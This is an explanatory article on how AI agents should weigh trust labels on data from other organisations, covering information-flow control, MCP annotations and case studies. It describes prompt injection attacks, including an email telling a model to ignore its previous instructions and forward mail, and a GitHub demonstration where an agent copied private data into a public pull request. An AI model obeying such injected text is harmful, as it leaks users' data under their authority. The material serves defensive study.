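# Trust in labelled data that crosses between AI systems: foreign labels, untrusted compartments and signed provenance

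## Trust domains, labels and the rules for combining them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, querying a database or paying an invoice. Much of what an agent reads comes from outside the organisation that runs it, so some systems label data, for example as "trusted" or "public", to let the software around the model control what the agent may do after reading it. The practice comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Its rules are simple and give firm guarantees inside a system whose operator assigns every label, but labels that arrive with data from another organisation's system are harder to handle.

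### Trust domains

Whether a system counts as "another's" depends on who controls it. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) defines an administrative trust domain as the set of things one authority governs: the users and programs, the cryptographic keys it accepts, the policies, the credentials, the controls on running software, the primary records, and the services that report whether a credential is still valid. The authority can change any of these without another domain's approval. A trust domain may be a whole company or a separately governed unit inside one.

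A network connection between two machines does not in itself put them in different trust domains. If a company's agent and customer database are in separate data centres and exchange messages over the internet, they still belong to one trust domain, because the company issued the keys at both ends, wrote both policies and can read both logs. Li and Xia make the same point about process boundaries and vendors' programming interfaces. Two programs on one rented server are in different domains if different firms hold their keys and keep their records.

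A real boundary changes the evidence that each side can get. In Li and Xia's opening example, an enterprise's agent asks a cloud provider to renew a service. The provider sees an authenticated request, but not what the employee originally asked for, what limits the enterprise set on the agent, or whether text the agent picked up along the way altered the task. The enterprise can hand over its log, but it also controls that log, so the provider would be accepting the enterprise's own account as proof. The paper is a conceptual study with no prototype, but its definition is still useful because it replaces a vague word with the answerable question of who can change the keys, the policy and the records.

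### How reading steers a language model

Outside data matters so much to an agent because a language model does not firmly separate the text it reads from the instructions it follows. In the usual agent loop, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the software keeps a conversation history that holds the developer's instructions, the user's task, the model's tool calls and their results. At every step it joins the whole history into a single string and passes that to the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the result as trusted instructions and untrusted data reaching the model in one stream of tokens (the fragments of text it processes), with no separation at the source. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore affect the model in the same way as a sentence from the user.

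In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in data so that a language model treats it as an instruction. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email comes from an attacker and tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model follows that text, the agent forwards the message with the user's authority, so the attacker only needs to get an email delivered.

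Developers train models to resist such text and mark off data with delimiters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past these measures, and conjectures that they always will. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules in the software around it. This advice holds even if the conjecture is wrong, and it also matters when there is no attacker, since models can misread harmless instructions.

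Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for calling tools on servers and receiving data from them. Those servers may belong to anyone, and the protocol's messages have metadata fields that can carry a label.

### Two kinds of label

An integrity label marks how far a system may rely on data to direct actions, and a confidentiality label marks who may read the data. In the simplest scheme, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is either public or secret. A more detailed confidentiality label names the authorised readers.

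Confidentiality and trust are independent, as Costa and colleagues illustrate with two searches. A search of a corporate database returns confidential, trusted data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data. The label "public" therefore indicates only who may read a page, not whether an agent should act on its contents.

"Integrity" has a second meaning in security writing. Li and Xia, like most people who work with signatures, use it to mean that nobody has altered a record since it was issued, so even a false statement can have integrity in that sense. An integrity label is about whether data can be relied on, so an unaltered copy of an untrusted web page remains untrusted.

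### Label, propagate, check

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an engineering post about agents, breaks the method into three steps. First, the system labels each piece of incoming data. Second, whatever the agent derives from the data takes the most restrictive labels of everything that influenced it, a rule engineers call label propagation or taint tracking. Third, before each tool call, a policy engine (ordinary software separate from the model) compares the labels with the rules and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

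For integrity, levels run from untrusted (the lowest) to trusted (the highest), and combined data takes the lowest level among its sources. Say an agent reads its company's list of approved suppliers, which is trusted, and a web article, which is not, and then writes a shortlist:

trusted + untrusted = untrusted

It makes no difference that most of the shortlist came from the approved list, because the article could have influenced any line of it. (Papers that speak of a "least upper bound" reach the same result: they rank untrusted above trusted, so their highest label is the lowest level here.)

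For confidentiality, the readers of combined data are the people who could read every source. Microsoft's example concerns a user, Alex, whose agent is answering unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who has no right to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its draft reply carries the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

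and the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. Had Priya copied Marco into her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. No attacker appears anywhere in this story; the label catches an ordinary slip.

Integrity labels can also be lists. Costa and colleagues describe a version that names everyone who could have written the data. Lists of writers combine by union, so each new source adds names. A long list of writers is a reason for caution, unlike a long list of readers, which allows the data to be shared more widely.

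Labels propagate coarsely through a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input shaped a given output. In the basic design of Costa and colleagues, the model's response therefore takes the combined label of every message and tool description it received. A tool's result takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. A single untrusted web page then causes everything that follows in the conversation to be labelled untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's label quickly becomes too restrictive in this way. This is the main reason for holding outside data in a compartment away from the model that plans the work.

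The third step provides the protection. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A consequential tool call may proceed only if the call and all its arguments are trusted, and data may leave through a channel only if everyone who reads that channel is an authorised reader of the data. The first rule blocks the forwarding requested by the malicious email, whatever the model outputs, because the request arose in a context that contained untrusted text. It also blocks the legitimate task, because a summary written after reading outside mail is just as untrusted, so a simple agent could no longer send it to the manager. The second rule limits what an injected instruction can leak but does not prevent injection.

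The researchers tested their own system, FIDES, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the benchmark when suitable policies were applied, but every design they tried, including FIDES, let practical attacks through when the policy checks were turned off. Labels protect a system only if its rules check them, and a rule that relies on a wrong label can allow an action it should block.

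### Where the rules come from

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, wrote for military and government computers that many users shared. Their model compares subjects (running programs, which stand in for users) with objects (files and other data). A subject S may have access to an object O only if

clearance(S) ≥ classification(O) and needs-to-know(S) ⊇ needs-to-know(O)

The second condition requires S to hold every need-to-know category that O carries. The central theorem, proved by induction, states that if the system starts in a state where every current access meets both conditions, and each new access also meets them, then no later state contains a compromise. A later version of the model adds a rule for writing, under which a program may modify only data at or above its own level, so that secrets cannot move to a lower level.

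Confidentiality rules do not keep data correct. Kenneth Biba took up that problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), with the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many routine programs need to read it, and in an emergency military logistics would depend on it. A single security level cannot express "readable by everyone, modifiable by almost no one", so Biba gave data a separate integrity level. One of his policies, the low-water mark, is the direct ancestor of the rule for combining integrity labels. After a program reads an object,

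new level of program = min(old level of program, level of object)

and the program may then modify only objects at or below its new level. From this he proved that if data passes along any chain of reads and writes, from a first object to a last, the last cannot have a higher integrity level than the first. The argument is short: each read pulls the program down to the level of what it has read, and each write goes level or down. Biba also saw the price. A program's level can only fall, so a program may lock itself out of files that it needs, with no remedy except a restart. Designers of agents have run into the same complaint half a century later.

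*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the general mathematics. Its model has a set of security classes, a relation X → Y meaning that information in class X may flow into class Y, and an operator that gives the class of any combination. Under a few mild assumptions these form a lattice, a structure in which any two classes have a least upper bound, the lowest class into which both may flow. The relation must be transitive. If X → Y and Y → Z are both permitted, a program can move data from X to Z through Y, so banning the direct flow would be inconsistent. This reasoning applies to one flow relation in force across a whole system. It does not support transitive trust, the inference that because one party trusts a second and the second trusts a third, the first may trust the third.

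Denning also showed why tracking copies is not enough. If b is not zero before the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", anyone who sees b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the assignment never ran. Costa and colleagues leave such implicit flows outside their guarantee, because an agent that had to prevent them could hardly use any tool with public effects after reading something secret. So an observer who sees the order of an agent's tool calls may still learn a little from it.

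### One authority behind the labels

These models all depend on somebody with authority over the whole system to assign the labels and enforce them. Bell and LaPadula wrote in their preface that they would assume "centralized access control" in the next volume and were only beginning to study distributed access. Biba's guarantee for his strict policy holds "only to the extent that integrity levels are properly assigned", and the assignment happens outside the model. Denning uses a single set of classes and a single flow relation.

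In a second theorem in the 1973 report, the system may raise a subject's clearance or lower an object's classification while it runs, and every state still counts as secure. Security in this sense depends on the labels, and the proof does not test whether they are correct.

Work on agents has kept this assumption. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes labels as properties of data during its lifetime within a computing system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the labels, and the mechanisms that propagate and enforce them, in the trusted computing base, which is the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Microsoft's guarantee likewise depends on labels that an attacker cannot manipulate.

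Suppose company A runs a purchasing agent that can pay invoices. Supplier B runs its own agent, which reads a public web page, C, and sends A's agent a summary labelled "trusted". The page gives new bank details for future payments.

A cannot change B's labelling policy or inspect B's records, so B's label is a foreign label for A, meaning one assigned in another trust domain. Under the rule of the lowest level, a summary of an untrusted page is untrusted, but B's label is higher. Someone at B may have confirmed the bank details and deliberately raised the label, which is called endorsement. Alternatively, B's policy may list C as a trusted source, B's agent may mark everything it sends as trusted, or text on the page may have manipulated the agent into applying the higher label. The message that reaches A looks the same in each case, and if A's software adopts the label, A's own policy check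 will allow the payment. What can A conclude from B's label?

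## Why a label from one domain does not establish trust in another

From the message alone, A can tell only that somebody labelled a summary "trusted". Today's formats for carrying labels between systems add little, because they leave each receiver to decide whose labels to believe.

### How labels travel today

The Model Context Protocol has had labels of a sort since March 2025. A server may describe each of its tools with tool annotations, which the Model Context Protocol project reviewed in a blog post of March 2026. Apart from a display name there are four, each either true or false:

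| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite data | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does | true |

The defaults assume the worst, so a client that follows them treats a tool without annotations as one that may delete data and return text from anywhere. Only openWorldHint concerns the data a tool returns, and it describes the tool in general rather than a particular result. Nuri (2025) points out in *MCP Tool Annotations* that a read-only tool can still put an attacker's text in front of the model, for example by fetching a program's logs.

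The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule was a compromise. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client choose how much weight to give it. Most clients trust a server's hints once the server is installed. Nuri found that by October 2026, most clients that act on annotations skipped the confirmation prompt for tools marked read-only.

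A draft Specification Enhancement Proposal, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations* (SEP-1913), would attach labels to the data as well. It comes from engineers at OpenAI and GitHub. *SEP-1862*, a related proposal also by SamMorrowDrums (2025), lists the new fields. A server could mark a result as sensitive, private, drawn from the open world or possibly malicious, and could add an attribution. Requests to tools would carry such marks too, and each item in a list of search results could have its own set.

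A summary by Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the familiar label propagation rules for combining the marks. Within a session, sensitivity can rise but never fall. A true-or-false mark is true for the result if it is true for any source, and attributions accumulate.

SEP-1913 is not yet part of the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists it as a draft. The protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* defines a draft as a proposal that has a sponsor and is still under informal review. The charter also leaves open whether tool responses should carry annotations at all. In October 2026 Nuri found the proposal still in draft, and the specification's July revision had kept the old annotations unchanged. Even if SEP-1913 were adopted, the server that returns the data would still declare how far to trust it.

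Microsoft and GitHub have built a working prototype that attaches labels to tool calls and their results. Each label is a small block of structured text in the protocol's general metadata field that gives an integrity level and a confidentiality level. The published examples contain no signature, issuer or date. GitHub's server labels files and issues (reports and requests that users post) "public" and "untrusted" if they come from public repositories, and "private" and "trusted" if they come from private ones.

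A false "trusted" integrity label can disable a confidentiality check as well. One of the prototype's sample policies governs an agent that posts messages to a workplace chat channel. If the call arose in a trusted context, the policy allows the message immediately. It compares the channel's members with the authorised readers only if the context is untrusted, and prompts the user if some members lack authorisation.

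*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a system that attaches labels to tools instead of data. SAMOS is a gateway, a program between an agent and its tools that inspects, labels, filters or blocks what passes. Each tool has two labels, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the confidentiality of where it writes, and each label is either high or low. The gateway also tracks the session's level. In the case study, a malicious issue in a public repository contains instructions for an agent to copy private material into that repository. Once the session has read the public issue, SAMOS blocks the agent's attempt to open a private repository.

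That protection depends on the marks. The thesis assumes that the tools "behave correctly", although it also warns that some can be actively malicious and recommends running each with the fewest permissions it needs. Either the tool's developer or the administrator who deploys it may write the marks, and the thesis treats this manual work as its main limitation. Who writes a mark matters for trust between domains, because a mark that A's administrator writes after examining B's tool is A's own label, while one that B's developer writes is foreign to A.

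### Six premises behind one label

To get from "B labels the summary trusted" to "A may rely on the summary to direct a payment", A has to assume all of the following:

1. B issued the label.
2. The label belongs to this data.
3. B was competent to judge the data, and reported its judgement honestly.
4. B means by "trusted" what A means by it.
5. No influence on the data dropped out of the label on the way.
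6. The judgement still holds.

An authenticated connection shows A that the message came from B's server, but not which program there wrote the label. Several could have written it, including the software that applies B's policy, a gateway that fills in missing labels, and the language model that composed the message. If the word "trusted" appears in the summary's text rather than in the metadata, it may have come from page C, because a model can copy what it reads. A's software should ignore any label that appears in the text. A signature can narrow down the issuer to whoever holds a particular key, but the published prototype format does not include one.

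**Which data it covers.** In the prototype format a label refers to a position in the message, such as "the whole result" or "the content field". A part without a label of its own inherits the label of the part that contains it. B's message might have this structure:

```
result:   supplier record
            name:         B
            contact:      accounts department
            new account:  copied from page C
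label:    whole result = trusted, public
```

B's staff maintain the name and the contact, so "trusted" may fairly describe most of the record. The account number inherits the label because nobody gave it a lower one. The label would also remain if a program between B and A replaced the number. Tool annotations are even less closely tied to the data, since B's supplier-directory tool has the same annotations whether it returns a checked record or a copied web page.

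B's agent may honestly report that the page looked genuine without being able to tell whether the account belongs to the intended payee. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013), a paper on trust in computer networks, separates evidence from what it calls jurisdiction. Some statements become true because the right party makes them. If the new account is B's own, B's finance department can settle which account B wants A to pay by announcing it. An agent that summarises web pages has no such authority, so its statement is evidence at most, and weak evidence if the page could have manipulated the agent. Both statements reach A labelled "B", so the label doesn't show A which one has authority behind it.

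Two systems can mean different things by "trusted". B may use the word for any page on a list of well-known sites, which would be a reasonable standard for a news digest, while A uses it for data that may direct payments. GitHub's rule labels the contents of private repositories "trusted". That suits a team whose members write everything in the repository themselves, but a private repository may also hold a customer's email that an employee pasted into an issue, and that text gets the same label. A receiver would therefore be mistaken to treat "trusted" as meaning "checked".

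Even with the simpler tool annotations, two conscientious developers can give similar tools opposite labels. The Model Context Protocol post acknowledges that "external" may mean outside the company network on one server and outside the local machine on another. Nuri marks a tool that queries a cluster of servers as open-world because the cluster is a separate system. He notes that under OpenAI's guide for plugin authors, a private workspace is not open-world merely because someone else hosts it.

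A cannot tell from B's label whether B lost track of something that influenced the data. Suppose B's agent reads web page C on Monday and saves a summary in B's supplier database, which does not store labels. On Tuesday another of B's agents reads the entry, labels it "trusted" because B's policy treats the database as an internal record, and sends it to A. Neither agent lied or broke its rules, but the label does not reflect the web page's influence.

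Such losses are easy to cause. In Microsoft's gateway, a developer has to write a function for each newly configured tool to work out the labels of its results from the labels of its arguments, and a mistake in any of these functions can drop an influence from the labels. SAMOS starts each new session at the low level unless the user chooses otherwise, so if an agent's memory carries over text from an earlier session, the gateway needs another way to determine where that text came from. SEP-1913 proposes marks that persist across agent sessions, but they would help only where every system on the path preserves them.

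A label can become outdated after another system has copied it. On Monday an employee at B telephones the owner of page C, confirms the account and raises the label. On Thursday the owner discovers that an intruder had diverted the calls, and B lowers the label in its own records. A still has Monday's copy and pays on Friday. B cannot correct A's copy, and without a date on the label, A has no reason to ask again.

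A signature from B would help A with the first two premises, since it can show which key issued a label and for exactly which data. Christianson gives a similar example, in which a telephone company posts the account numbers for customers' payments on a public notice board and signs the board so that an attacker cannot substitute her own. A footnote adds that customers can then be sure only of seeing the numbers the company attempted to post, so the signature will still verify if a clerk copied the wrong number.

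### Why trust does not pass along a chain

A might try to avoid these questions by appealing to transitive trust, the principle that if A trusts B as a supplier and B trusts page C, then A may trust page C. This seems plausible partly because a similar relation, which Christianson calls reliance, does pass along chains. If A relies on B for a task and B relies on C, then A relies on C whether or not A has heard of C. The Columbia University lecture slide *Transitive Trust* adds that A often does not know about the relationship, and that the whole arrangement is only as secure as its weakest link.

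So A is exposed to page C as soon as it acts on B's summary, whether or not it has good reason to accept that exposure. The phrase "transitive trust" does not distinguish between being exposed and having good reason to accept the exposure.

Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued that designers need not accept the principle that trust is transitive. They use the term "unintensional transitivity" for when B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent, and sometimes without A's awareness. This happens when A is software that adopts B's labels, because A begins to trust every web site that B adds to its list of trusted sources.

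Christianson's later paper makes the argument precise by treating trust as a rule of inference:

A trusts B about X = if A believes that B says X, then A believes X

He splits the rule into two parts:

A trusts B to be honest about X = if A believes that B says X, then A believes that B believes X

A trusts B to be competent about X = if A believes that B believes X, then A believes X

Together the two parts give back the original rule. He then tries to prove that trust is transitive. He assumes that A trusts B's honesty and competence about X, that A believes B trusts C about X, and that A has heard C say X. A can then reason that B would believe X if B knew what C had said, because B trusts C. Since A trusts B's competence, A should believe X as well.

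The proof does not depend on B's honesty. Its error is to assume that C's words mean the same to B as they do to A. Christianson shows this with a story adapted from the 1997 paper. Carol, who keeps a backup of Bob's secret key, faces a shutdown while Bob is offline. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. By an arrangement that Alice does not know about, Bob takes this message to mean that Carol has destroyed the key. Alice trusts Bob and Bob is right to trust Carol, yet Alice would be wrong to believe what Carol told her. Bob and Carol have together deceived Alice, but Bob has not betrayed her trust in his word, because he has said nothing to her.

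The same thing can happen between companies. B's staff may know that the owner of page C publishes new account numbers before the bank has activated them, so they treat the page as advance notice and wait for a letter before paying. Their trust in the page is sound because they wait for the letter. A doesn't know about the letter and would pay straight away. Christianson proposes tying trust to what B says to A in particular, and letting A decide whether to trust what B says to others as well.

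Treating trust as transitive also tends to extend it further than anyone intended. Certification authorities vouch for which cryptographic key belongs to whom. In Christianson's example, they form a tree with one authority at the top and two below it. If a client of one lower authority wants the key of a client of the other, they have to assume that trust passes up the tree and back down. By the same reasoning, every client has to trust every authority in the tree.

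This does not mean that trust can never pass along a chain. Jaggard, Syverson and Meadows (2024), in *A Logic of Sattestation*, set out conditions under which it can. They write about web addresses. One site can issue a signed statement, a "sattestation", that another site's address and key belong together, and can add a label such as "news". For a party P, a site S and a label ℓ, their logic separates three beliefs (in simplified notation):

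P trusts ⟨S, ℓ⟩: site S has the property ℓ

P trusts ⟨S, sattestor(ℓ)⟩: S may state which other sites have ℓ

P trusts ⟨S, sattestor\*(ℓ)⟩: S may also name further sites that can make such statements

Permission to name others includes permission to vouch, but none of these beliefs follows from a weaker one. For example, P may be certain that S is a news site and still give no weight to S's statements about other sites.

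The basic rule for accepting a label then has four conditions:

if P trusts ⟨S, sattestor(ℓ₁)⟩, and S says ⟨T, ℓ₂⟩, and T says ⟨T, ℓ₃⟩, and ℓ₁ ⪰ ℓ₂ ⪰ ℓ₃, then P trusts ⟨T, ℓ₂⟩

The sign ⪰ means "is at least as broad as". This condition limits S to the subjects for which P accepts its labels. In the paper's example, a directory in a company's engineering division may label engineering research sites but not a server in marketing. T must also claim a matching label for itself, so that an attestor's mistake alone cannot give T a label.

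A may believe that B is a genuine supplier without accepting B's word about web pages. A may also accept B's word about some web pages without letting B decide who else can vouch for bank accounts. If A's software adopts every label in B's messages, including labels that B copied from its own suppliers, A has let B decide whom else to trust, which is the broadest of these permissions, without ever choosing to. A client comes close to this when it accepts every hint from a server because a user once installed that server.

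Jaggard and colleagues also prove that everything P trusts is either one of P's initial assumptions or linked to them by a chain of delegations. Passing a label between domains is therefore not enough to make P trust it; P must have made a decision at the start of the chain. The proof assumes that attestors state only what they believe and that every party can tell which labels are broader than others. The logic also leaves out time, so it cannot represent a domain changing owners, although they suggest that a later version could compute how long each conclusion stays valid. A would therefore still need evidence that the attestors are honest, that the parties share the labels' meaning and that the attestations are current.

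### Errors over several hops

Even if A has chosen each delegation carefully, mistakes accumulate. Say a summary passes through five organisations, and each labels it correctly with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, all five labels are correct with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

and nearly one summary in four reaches A with a mistake somewhere behind its label. The figure of 0.95 is only an illustration, but it is not especially pessimistic. If each of the six premises held independently with probability 0.99, they would all hold at a single hop with probability 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94.

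Correct steps later in the chain do not repair an earlier mistake. If the first organisation wrongly raises a label and the other four propagate it as the rules require, the last label is still wrong. Similarly, Kuntze and Schmidt argue in *Transitive trust in mobile scenarios* that when login credentials pass between mobile networks, what comes out of the chain cannot be stronger than the original credential.

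The errors may well not be independent. The five organisations may use the same language model, so that a page which misleads one misleads them all, or four of them may simply copy the first one's label. This does not greatly change the probability that all five labels are correct, which lies between 0.75, if no two errors ever coincide, and 0.95, if they always do. However, agreement between the labels would be strong evidence if they came from five separate investigations, but it adds nothing to the first label if the other four are copies.

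Average accuracy describes how well B's software labels ordinary traffic. An attacker can try out wordings until the software mislabels one, and then send only that one. The chance of a correct label for that message may be close to zero, even if the software labels 95 in 100 ordinary pages correctly.

### Labels that lower trust and labels that raise it

A does not have to throw foreign labels away. It can use them in one direction by combining B's label with its own rating of B as a source:

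level that A uses = min(A's level for data from B, level on B's label)

B's label can lower A's trust rating for data from B, but it cannot raise it. If A rates data from B as untrusted, the summary is untrusted whatever label B gave it. If A rates B's data as trusted but B marks this summary untrusted, A lowers the summary's rating. Similarly, A can accept a confidentiality label from B that removes readers, but A needs proof that B has the right to admit readers before accepting a label that adds them.

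The two directions are treated differently because a mistake in one can do more harm than a mistake in the other. A loses some time if B wrongly marks good data as untrusted, but may lose the payment if B wrongly marks bad data as trusted.

Labels that are too strict can waste considerable time, though. B may mark everything untrusted to protect itself from blame, and A's agent will then refer every invoice to a person. Since levels never rise again within a session, one message marked untrusted also restricts all the work that follows it. A hostile sender could mark messages this way on purpose to halt A's agent. Microsoft warns in its post that constant requests for approval make reviewers less vigilant, so overly strict labels can also lead to careless approvals.

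If A deletes whatever a sender marks as malicious, a sender can use a false warning to get rid of a competitor's invoice or a genuine safety notice. A avoids this by using the lower label only to restrict what the data can cause its agent to do, and by keeping the data where a person can still find it.

Missing labels need the same treatment as low-trust ones, because anyone who can remove a label could otherwise remove a warning. Software does not always follow this rule. According to Nuri, the editor VS Code asks users to review the output of an open-world tool only if the server has explicitly marked it as open-world, although the protocol's default is to treat unmarked tools as open-world. Labels also go missing by accident. Version 1 of the protocol's Python toolkit accepts annotation names in version 2's spelling without reporting an error, and sends them as keys that clients do not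 recognise. A client that follows the defaults then asks for more confirmations than it needs, while one that treats a missing label as a sign of safety asks for too few.

### Incoming and outgoing labels

When A receives an integrity label, it depends on B having told the truth. When A sends out data with a confidentiality label, it depends on B to enforce the label afterwards. The table gives all four cases:

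| Label | Data from B to A | Data from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A depends on B's truthfulness | B depends on A's truthfulness |
| Confidentiality | B depends on A's enforcement | A depends on B's enforcement |

Suppose A sends B its purchasing forecast, with a label that lets only two named buyers at B read it. Before sending the message, A's policy engine can check that it is addressed to those two people. After that, only B's systems can stop someone from forwarding the forecast, loading it into a shared search index or giving it to an agent that writes to outsiders. B may also be unable to interpret the label. The sample message from Microsoft's prototype identifies authorised readers by account identifiers, which a company with a different directory could not match to people.

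The two kinds of dependence also differ in timing. A can call the payee before deciding whether to rely on B's summary, and a false integrity label does little damage until money moves. With the forecast, A has to decide before sending it, because no later check can make B's copy secret again. A careful sender therefore considers whether it would accept everyone at B as a reader, and treats the names on the label as a request unless it has evidence that B enforces such labels.

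An agent that calls outside tools faces both problems in the same exchange, since the prototype labels requests as well as results. The search terms A's agent sends to B's server may reveal something confidential, and the results may contain an injected instruction. Trusting B to keep secrets gives A no reason to believe that B checks web pages for injected instructions.

### Contracts and shared administration

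Companies routinely act on each other's labels. A hospital relies on a laboratory's "verified" label, and a retailer relies on a supplier's "inspected" label. It would be strange if software agents could never do the same, and most of the sources discussed here allow it in some form.

Labels are easiest to trust when the systems share an administrator. According to the Model Context Protocol post, annotations from an enterprise's own internal servers can drive policy, while those from an unknown server installed from the internet are informational at best. *Five Theses on Security Protocols* (Williams, 2010) similarly proposes allowing transitive trust only at a scale where it is likely to work, such as one corporation, or as a first step towards direct trust. Trusting labels under shared administration is compatible with the argument about foreign labels, since a label that stays within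 one trust domain is not foreign. However, a subsidiary may be a separate domain if it runs its own servers and its parent cannot inspect the logs.

Separate companies can use a contract, which Kuntze and Schmidt name as the common remedy when trust covers different things in different domains. A contract can greatly strengthen some of the six premises. It can define "trusted" as "an employee has confirmed the account by calling a number already on file", require B to keep the records of those calls and let A inspect them, and oblige B to report a withdrawn confirmation within an hour.

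Trust can also rest on an agreement about who pays for a mistake. Christianson observes that A may sensibly trust B without believing B to be trustworthy, because an insurer has agreed to cover the loss. He mentions a scheme named Trust\*, in which parties underwrite one another and this form of trust is transitive. If page C was false, B compensates A and then recovers the money from whoever guaranteed the page to B, so A never needs to know about C. The guarantee must be large enough, and B must be able to pay. It also covers only losses that money can make good, which excludes most leaks of personal data.

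Third parties can also add some assurance. Nuri reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require annotations before they list a server in their directories, and that such directories reject servers whose annotations do not match their tools. A reviewer can compare an annotation with a tool's code, but cannot inspect web pages that the tool will fetch later.

A contract has a similar gap. B promises to take certain steps before it labels data "trusted", but A's software still has to find out whether B took them for this summary. If text on page C manipulated B's agent into attaching the label, B has broken its promise without knowing it, and the message looks the same as if an employee had decided to attach the label.

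A can still give B's label some weight, as long as A decides how much. The logic of Jaggard and colleagues allows this through local axioms, optional rules by which one party decides that anything with one label also counts as having another. Under such a rule, A might accept B's mark "account confirmed by telephone" for changes to B's own account, for payments up to €5,000 and for seven days after the call, and treat everything else from B as untrusted. The summary of page C, labelled only "trusted", would not qualify, so A's agent could read it but could not use it to change where the money goes.

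## Cases and experiments in which misplaced trust passed between systems

Company A and its supplier are invented, but investigators and researchers have documented real systems that accepted something from another system on invalid grounds. Hardly any of those systems labelled their data. They trusted a message because of the account, token or fellow agent that delivered it. The evidence therefore concerns the kind of trust that a label would make explicit and does not measure how well labels work.

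### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a stranger could get private data out of a GitHub account through the owner's agent. In the demonstration, the owner had connected Claude Desktop, a chat program that can call tools, to GitHub's official MCP server. The account held a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing a prompt injection. They then asked the agent, as an ordinary user might, to look at the open issues.

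The server returned the issue to the model. The model then requested the contents of private repositories from the server and wrote what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move abroad and the owner's salary.

GitHub's server treated a request made with the owner's credentials as one the owner wanted. The request came from the owner's agent, so the origin premise held in a narrow sense. The propagation premise failed because the request carried no record that a stranger's text had prompted it.

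The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own repositories and report no real victim. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* calls it a proof of concept and says it exploited no bug in the server. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the attack works only if the user approves calls without reading them or has turned confirmations off. Invariant Labs, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, reports that many users turn them off but gives no figures. It also says the weakness affects every agent that uses the server, whatever the model, although the demonstration used only Claude 4 Opus.

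Among other remedies, it proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak without anyone having to recognise the issue as malicious. Confidentiality labels could also have stopped it, if a policy engine had blocked the agent from writing private data to a public page.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, sold by Salesloft. Customers connect it to their systems, such as their customer records at Salesforce, by granting it OAuth tokens. An OAuth token is a string of characters that lets a program into an account without its password.

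Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* publishes the findings of Mandiant, whom Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025 an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from its repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had granted. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from Salesforce accounts to between 8 and 18 August. The intruder exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords and access keys to other systems. On 9 August the intruder also used stolen tokens to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift application's tokens on 20 August.

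A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* spoke of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", a figure that accounts of the breach often give as the number of victims. Salesforce referred at the time to a "small number of customers", and The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. Exposure also varied by customer. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found its Salesforce records untouched but one mailbox exposed through Drift's email connection.

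Drift is a case of inherited access. Customers relied, in Christianson's sense, on Drift, and Drift relied on Salesloft's GitHub account, so a break-in at that account exposed the customers too. The intruder did not need to mislabel data or mislead a language model.

The premises of origin and currency both failed. Origin failed because someone other than Drift presented the tokens. Clari/Salesloft later told customers that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of network addresses, and that they should treat an authenticated connection from anywhere else as suspect. The source address was therefore evidence against the intruder's requests, but a valid token was enough to get in. Currency failed because customers had judged Drift safe when they connected it, and the tokens still worked after that judgement had stopped being true.

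In both the GitHub demonstration and the Drift breach, the investigators found no flaw in the platform that released the data. Each platform accepted a valid credential that allowed far more than the task required. Software at company A that accepts B's "trusted" label would make the same mistake. CyberScoop reports that the Drift thefts stopped once Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked the tokens, a remedy that a copied label lacks.

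### Several servers behind one agent

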